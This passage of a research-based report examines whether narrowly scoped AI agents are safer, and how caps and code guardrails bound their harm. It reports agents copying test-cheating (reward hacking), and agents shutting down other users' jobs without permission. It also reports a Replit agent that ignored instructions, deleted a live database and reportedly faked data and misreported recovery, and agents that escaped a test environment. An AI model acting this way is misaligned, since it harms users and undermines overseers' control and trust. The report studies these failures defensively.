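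Making a model resistant to misalignment before anyone specializes it would help, but one attempt failed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), narrow harmful fine-tuning misaligned models even though their original training data had made them better behaved.

### What harmless specialization does

Few companies would deliberately train an agent on bad advice, but even ordinary data from one domain seems to weaken a model's safety training in some cases. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), several studies have found severe damage after fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites similar findings for models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law.

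*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports an experiment closer to how companies build agents. Llama 3.3, an open model, leaked confidential information in 4.6 percent of test scenarios before fine-tuning, 15.5 percent after fine-tuning on harmless records of an agent using tools, and about 24 percent after fine-tuning on adversarial records. Filtering the adversarial records to make them benign did not help. In separate tests, none of the models schemed or pretended to be aligned, so the damage was limited to certain situations.

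Domingues and colleagues got a more reassuring result. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. The studies may not conflict, because they measure different things. Harmless fine-tuning might make a model more likely to do something harmful when asked, but not unprompted. The leaking experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, but it used only one base model.

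### Safety on unfamiliar tasks

One recent result supports narrow scope more directly. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained some agents to imitate a safe teacher and others to imitate an unsafe one that did the same tasks but ignored safety. They then compared how closely each agent matched its teacher on training tasks and on new ones.

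One agent flew a simulated drone to a target. Its safe teacher either avoided banned areas or allowed for disturbances such as wind. Another agent, a small language model, worked with customer records. Its safe teacher avoided risky actions, such as saving personal information without telling the user, and warned about invalid email addresses.

| Agent | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
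|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Safe, avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 145 |
| Drone | Safe, allows for disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On the tasks they were trained on, the agents learned safe behavior about as well as unsafe behavior. On new tasks, the customer-records agent's error rose by 57 percent after learning from the safe teacher and by 7 percent after learning from the unsafe one.

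A small change in a task can require a large change in how to do it safely. If a drone's target moves a meter to the left and ends up behind a no-fly zone, a pilot ignoring the zone only has to steer slightly further left, but a pilot avoiding it may need a completely different route.

Slutzky and colleagues made this idea precise for a simple mathematical model of control. Let *K*(*Q*) be the best controller for task *Q*. The Lipschitz constant of *K* is the largest value of

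‖*K*(*Q*₁) − *K*(*Q*₂)‖ / ‖*Q*₁ − *Q*₂‖

over all pairs of different tasks, or roughly how much the right controller can change for a given change in the task. Functions with a large constant are generally harder to learn from examples. Slutzky and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the constant with safety requirements can be any number of times larger than the constant without them. The proof doesn't guarantee that it is larger in every case, but it was consistently larger in their simulations.

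This favors an agent that does only the tasks it has practiced, because its safe behavior never has to carry over to new ones. It gives much less support to an agent that is merely confined to one domain. The trained and new customer-records tasks all belonged to one domain, and safety still carried over badly. A company that tells its agent to "handle customer records" has given it a domain with many tasks, and customers will keep thinking of new ones.

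The experiments covered only imitation learning, used a language model that was tiny by current standards, and measured distance from a teacher instead of harm. A larger model might be better at carrying over safe behavior.

### Narrow agents in groups

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, each with a small part. Recent experiments show that this can make the whole system less safe, even when every agent keeps to its part.

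Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The goals included catching at least 95 percent of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These two goals were incompatible because catching that many cases in the test group would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

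A single agent usually put more weight on the patients than a team did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, a team in which a manager split the job among eight programmers caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two older models and almost zero for the two weakest. On another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's ability did not predict how well it would work in a team.

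Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice its harmful results, and to fix them. Accounting for these three behaviors removed 84 percent of the gap. Each agent had a narrow programming assignment and mostly stuck to it, as employers normally want. Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, worked much better, especially when combined with a written safety specification.

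Giving each person a separate agent also causes trouble. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had an agent. In one of its four settings, researchers shared a limited computing budget. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent. As teams grew from four agents to 16, many agents stopped doing anything. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, but Opus 5 agents never did.

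Some of these failures were easy to repair. In a simulated clinic, the researchers gave every agent better instructions, including one to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering alternatives. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. This suggests that the agents could already do the job but lacked a clear rule about priorities.

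Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. One GPT model cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone and 94 percent of the time after it saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

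Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbors, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread.

The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another study found more copying by an earlier Claude model than by a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

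Agents can harm one another without communicating. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads every day. Travel time on a road was 20 + 80 × (its share of the drivers) minutes, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the less crowded road, the average trip took 64 minutes. With an added warning that many drivers would see the message and switch, nearly every agent avoided the less crowded road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but they rarely did, even after 100 rounds.

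Groups of people who got the same warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80, so the harm fell on whoever the agents were driving for. Claude and Gemini models, and the GPT model when it had time to reason, shifted in the same direction without getting stuck, so getting stuck is not a fixed property of AI agents.

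The cause seems to be that identical agents react alike to identical information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) supports this with a test of groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between two services. Giving each agent a different number reduced the losses, while giving all nine the same number did not help as much. Testing a single agent would not reveal this weakness, just as testing a single trading program would not have revealed the flash crash.

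### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr, was using it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent deleted his company's live database. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

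According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes a permanent loss and says that the agent made up data to hide its mistake. That entry is an AI-generated summary, so Fortune's account of the recovery is probably more reliable. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause.

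The failure lay in the agent's permissions rather than its task. It was built to develop software, but it could change the live database while doing so. The only supervision was an instruction, which the agent ignored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". The company responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data, and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

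### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, according to a Financial Times story summarized in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to the newspaper's four unnamed sources, whose account is quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* reports that one of the four said engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention".

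Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings. It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it.

Both accounts could be true, though Amazon has a product to protect and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. The permissions failed if Amazon is right, and supervision failed as well if the sources are right, because nobody checked the plan before the agent carried it out. Amazon's comparison with manual work is correct about access, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but it doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. Either way, the task was ordinary for a coding agent.

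Amazon has also denied reports that AI-written code caused several outages of its online store. It says that only one recent incident involved AI tools, and that the cause was a person's mistake, which Amazon's systems allowed to spread further than it should have.

Limits on where an agent can operate may fail even during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that some of its agents had left a test environment and attacked another company's systems, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

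### How agents compare with the older systems

The harm in the Replit and Kiro incidents depended on the agents' authority to act, as it did with most of the older systems. An agent that could only propose a deletion would have done no damage. Neither incident involved legal power over the public, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a benefits agency gave an agent the authority that Robodebt had.

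Coupling explains why the Kiro interruption was much less serious than the AWS outage two months earlier. Both lasted more than half a day. The program behind the October outage did far more harm than Kiro, even though it could only update address records and Kiro could write and run software. Many other services depended on DynamoDB, but hardly anything depended on Cost Explorer.

An agent takes far longer over each step than Knight's router did, so a person may have time to read its plan. But the router needed millions of trades to lose $460 million, whereas an agent can delete a database with one command, so the extra time helps only if the person intervenes before that command runs.

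Agents may have an advantage over older systems when their information is wrong. MCAS acted on a broken vane because it had no way to check the reading. In Vaid's experiments the faulty input was a test, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported it every time. This advantage is unreliable, since the GPT models had the same instructions and usually copied the cheat once they saw it accepted. Agents also face a risk that MCAS did not, because they read text written by other people. Somebody can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent may mistake them for part of its job and carry them out.

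Interaction between automated systems could become a bigger problem than it was in the 2010 flash crash, because thousands of agents with different owners may run on the same model, whereas the trading firms wrote their own programs. The road experiment shows that agents sharing a model can produce very bad results together, though only in a simple game.

The biggest difference between Knight's router and an AI agent is how well a description of the job predicts what the system can do. Anyone who knew that the router sent orders knew everything it could do, even if they underestimated its speed. People who know that an agent writes software or fixes cloud services still know little about which actions it might take along the way. To find out, they have to look at its tools and permissions, which were too broad at Replit and, by Amazon's own account, at AWS.

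## What would put a ceiling on the harm a domain-limited agent can do

An agent's tools and permissions determine what it can do, but the company that owns it also needs to know how much damage it could do before someone stops it. The usual way to estimate a risk is to calculate the average loss, which can be small even when the worst case would bankrupt the company.

### The average loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from an automated decision into three parts:

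E[Loss] = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

*P*(*F*) is the chance that the system fails. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level *A*, and E[*S* | *H*] is the average size of the harm when it happens. *A* runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores: how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly they would notice a failure.

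A hypothetical lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3 percent of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000 on average. If 85 percent of the failures take effect, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application, or $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers catch most of the failures and only 15 percent take effect, the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month. The lender can therefore avoid most of the loss without making the AI more accurate.

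The framework is useful for organizing the problem, but Srivastava and Sah have not tested it on real data, and its assumptions exclude some automation disasters. They assume that harm happens only after a failure, which leaves out the flash crash, where no program is known to have malfunctioned. They also assume that automation doesn't affect how often a system fails, although they concede that it may have discouraged testing at Knight Capital.

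Srivastava and Sah estimate that a way to halt trading within five minutes, along with human approval of unusual orders, would have cut the chance of harm at Knight from 90 to 15 percent. But a five-minute halt would mainly have reduced the loss, to about $50 million at Knight's average rate. Their formula keeps the size of the harm fixed as automation changes, which they list as an open question. They also work backward from the loss to a 98 percent chance that Knight's installation would fail, but a single failure can't show that failure was that likely.

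Most importantly, the formula gives an average, not a maximum. An agent that loses $100 in one of every 100 decisions has an expected loss of $1 per decision. An agent that loses $1 million in one of every million decisions has the same expected loss, but only this second agent could ruin a small company.

### The worst case for a refund agent

An owner who wants a ceiling can ignore the chance of failure and assume that the agent does the most damaging thing its permissions allow:

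1. List every action the agent's tools and permissions allow, whatever its job is supposed to be, and find the most damaging one.
2. Multiply that damage by the number of times the agent could repeat the action before someone stops it.
3. Multiply the result by the number of copies that could have the same fault.
4. Check whether an automatic limit would stop the agent sooner, and if so, use the lower figure.
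5. Look for harm that the figure doesn't count.

A hypothetical store uses an AI agent to issue refunds, and the payment system rejects any refund above $200. A fault makes the agent issue five $200 refunds a second to people who aren't owed anything, and staff need 10 minutes to stop it. The store can lose 5 × $200 × 600 seconds = $600,000. Real products already do this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

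| Arrangement | Most the fault can cost |
|---|---|
| One copy, no cap | $600,000 |
| 40 copies, no cap | $24 million |
| 40 copies, each with a cap of $20,000 an hour | $800,000 in the first hour |
| 40 copies sharing one cap of $20,000 an hour | $20,000 in the first hour |

Each copy would reach its own cap in 20 seconds, and all 40 together would reach the shared cap in half a second. The caps would stop the losses faster than anyone could react, but people would still have to fix the fault eventually because an hourly cap resets. If nobody noticed the problem for a day, the agents could lose $480,000 under the shared cap.

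The comparison is unfair to separate caps because the shared cap is 40 times smaller in total. Forty separate caps of $500 would set the same ceiling. The advantage of sharing is that a busy copy can use what idle copies don't need, so the store can set a lower total without turning away as many honest customers. A shared cap also stays the same when the store adds copies, while with separate caps each new copy adds $20,000 to the possible hourly loss. The Market Access Rule already requires something similar of American brokers, who must have a limit for the whole firm as well as for each customer.

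### Faults that copies share

The expected loss doesn't reveal the danger of a shared fault. Suppose each of the 40 copies has a 1 percent chance of the $600,000 fault in a given year. The expected loss is $240,000 whether the copies fail independently or all at once. If they fail independently, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will fail, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that four or more will. If they share the fault, there is a 1 percent chance of losing $24 million.

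Copies of one agent have the same model, instructions and tools, so the store should assume that they will fail together. Buying models from several companies may only partly solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as combining independent programs would have.

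Researchers disagree about how much models have in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the measured similarity can almost disappear when the analyst changes the baseline for what independent models would do. For example, two models may both miss a question because it is hard. But this dispute matters little for a ceiling on harm, since models that fail on the same hard cases still fail together.

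Staged release limits the loss from faults that appear right away. If the store tried each new version on two copies first, such a fault could cost at most $1.2 million, even without a cap.

### When a cap holds

A cap has to work even if the agent ignores it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes between telling an agent how much of its budget remains, which relies on its cooperation, and having a separate program halt it. Even a separate program can act too late to enforce a limit on computing costs, because the price of a call to a language model depends on how much text it processes and generates, so the exact cost may be known only after the call.

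One way to cap an agent's spending is to set aside the most a model call could cost before making it. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes such a system. Its cap holds only if the cost estimates are high enough, the provider enforces its own output limit, and prices don't change partway through. Refunds are easier to cap because the amount is known before the payment.

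A limit on each action is much weaker than a limit on the total. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, compared the two in a small simulation of a refund agent that handled five kinds of customer request. The simulation counted both wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals as losses, because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would have looked perfect. Chen's alternative to a fixed limit prices each risky action cautiously and subtracts that price from a running budget. If too little of the budget is left, the system does something safer, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve.

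| Limit | Average loss | Share of the agent's authority it could use |
|---|---|---|
| None | $302 | 100% |
| Fixed limit on each action | $287 | 75% |
| Small running budget | $13 | 20% |
| Medium running budget | $52 | 63% |
| Larger running budget | $147 | 77% |

The running budget left the agent about as free to act as the fixed limit did, but roughly halved the loss. With only five kinds of request, the exact numbers aren't reliable. Chen also found that an earlier version of the system did not count small payments, so it would have blocked a $500 refund but allowed ten $50 coupons. MCAS had a similar weakness before its redesign, because its limit applied to each activation and not to the total.

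The budget also has to be too small to cover the worst single action. In Chen's database tests, no agent with a budget of 6,250 units carried out a destructive action, such as deleting a whole table. At 6,500 units, which was enough for one such action, agents carried one out in 53 percent of runs. The average loss rose from $227 to $947, about the same as with no limit. An action that could ruin the company therefore needs a separate block that no budget can override.

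Retries can also make a cap ineffective. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies systems where a later step can send work back to an earlier one and give it a fresh set of attempts. If each step has its own limit on sending work back, two steps can restart each other forever without either exceeding its limit. A single limit for the whole job prevents this.

Finally, somebody has to check that the cap exists. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits in their own work that they had written down but never enforced, including one that a mathematical result depended on. They also found 47 checks that passed when their target was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting its work. All 47 had gone through code review. The simplest way to test a cap is to try to exceed it with worthless transactions, and the test needs repeating after every software update.

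### Rules outside the model

A cap limits how much an agent does, but the agent's owner may also want to rule out some actions entirely. Hong and colleagues, who measured how often agents break rules in their prompts, also tested what they call symbolic guardrails. These are ordinary program code that checks an agent's action before it takes effect. For example, the code can reject a cancellation unless the ticket belongs to the customer who asked for it.

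One paper examined 80 collections of tests for agent safety and found that 85 percent never stated rules precise enough to check. Only five gave such rules for an agent's work in general, and all five were for agents confined to one domain. This supports the claim that narrow systems are easier to specify, although 20 of the 25 collections for domain-specific agents gave no such rules.

Hong and colleagues examined the rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74 percent), 88 of them with simple checks. The other 33 mostly concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, or judgments such as whether a customer had really asked for compensation.

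Guardrails might have made the agents less useful by blocking legitimate work, but the agents completed slightly or substantially more tasks with them:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The airline improvements could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails help because the agent gets an error message explaining what was wrong and can try again, when it might otherwise finish the task incorrectly.

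No agent broke an enforced rule, because the code rejected every action that would have broken one. This doesn't show that the rules were the right ones. A language model wrote the medical rules, and a hospital might need different ones. Still, the same airline agent, with the same job, often broke these rules when they appeared only in its prompt, which is good evidence that narrow scope helps when something outside the model enforces it.

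Companies can buy this kind of enforcement. A Korean news report, *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* (최, 2026), describes an AWS feature that lets an agent start a refund but not change the steps that follow. The company's existing software checks whether the customer is eligible, gets a manager's approval and makes the payment, always in that order.

### Harm that the cap doesn't count

The $20,000 ceiling covers only the money the refund agents pay out. It can fail as a limit on total harm in three situations.

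Other people may react to what the agents do in ways that cause harm outside the cap. If word spread that the store was refunding anyone who asked, false claims would use up each hour's allowance within seconds. Honest customers might then ask their banks to reverse their payments, and the cap doesn't cover those reversals. In the flash crash, the fund company sold exactly as many contracts as it had planned, so a limit on its total sales would not have protected the investors who sold Accenture shares for a cent.

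An agent's output may also feed a system that people depend on. If a store sells medicine and its software cancels the delivery of anything refunded, a mistaken $30 refund could leave someone without insulin but count as only $30 toward the cap. Similarly, the AWS outage began with the deletion of one set of address records, and no reasonable limit on the number of deletions would have prevented it. Chen treats commitments to outside parties as a separate category because the company can't undo them alone, and no budget can cover that.

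Harm can also build up slowly within the cap. A fault that wasted $5,000 an hour would never reach the limit but would cost nearly $44 million in a year. A fault that wrongly refused refunds would use none of the allowance, however many customers were denied money they were owed. Robodebt was closer to this second case, since it did its damage through years of ordinary-looking decisions. A monthly limit would catch some slow losses, but to catch wrongful refusals, the store would need to check a random sample of decisions and suspend the agent's rule if appeals kept succeeding for the same reason.

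The first two problems are worse for agents connected to important systems. The refund agent's ceiling might be fairly accurate for a shop that sells shoes, but when an agent trades shares or controls a power line, the direct loss could be a small part of the total harm.

### What limits cost

Lee and colleagues found that 12 of the 35 developers they interviewed had to trade safety measures against their agents' performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is. Taking away a tool prevents its legitimate uses too, whereas the guardrails in the experiments blocked only forbidden actions, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. More of the developers, 22, complained about the engineering work needed to build the controls and keep them up to date.

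Controls that need fewer resources often rely on another language model to check the agent's work. Seventeen developers worried that such controls were themselves inconsistent. A checker that resembles the agent may miss the same mistakes. Checking can therefore reduce the number of failures, but it can't guarantee a ceiling on harm.

A tight cap will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. The store's shared cap allows only 100 refunds of $200 an hour, so honest claims after a product recall could exhaust it. This would do little harm, because customers can wait or talk to a person. In other domains a stop can do damage, as trading halts did when they left investors unable to price related funds.

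False stops also give people a reason to loosen the limits. Lee and colleagues report that ten developers said safety work competed with other business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. After a recall, a manager could reasonably raise the refund cap to $200,000 an hour and then forget to lower it. A fault that then went unnoticed for ten hours overnight could cost $2 million. Boeing also had a practical reason to let MCAS move the stabilizer further, but left the hazard rating unchanged. The store could make temporary increases expire automatically and recalculate the worst case before approving permanent ones.
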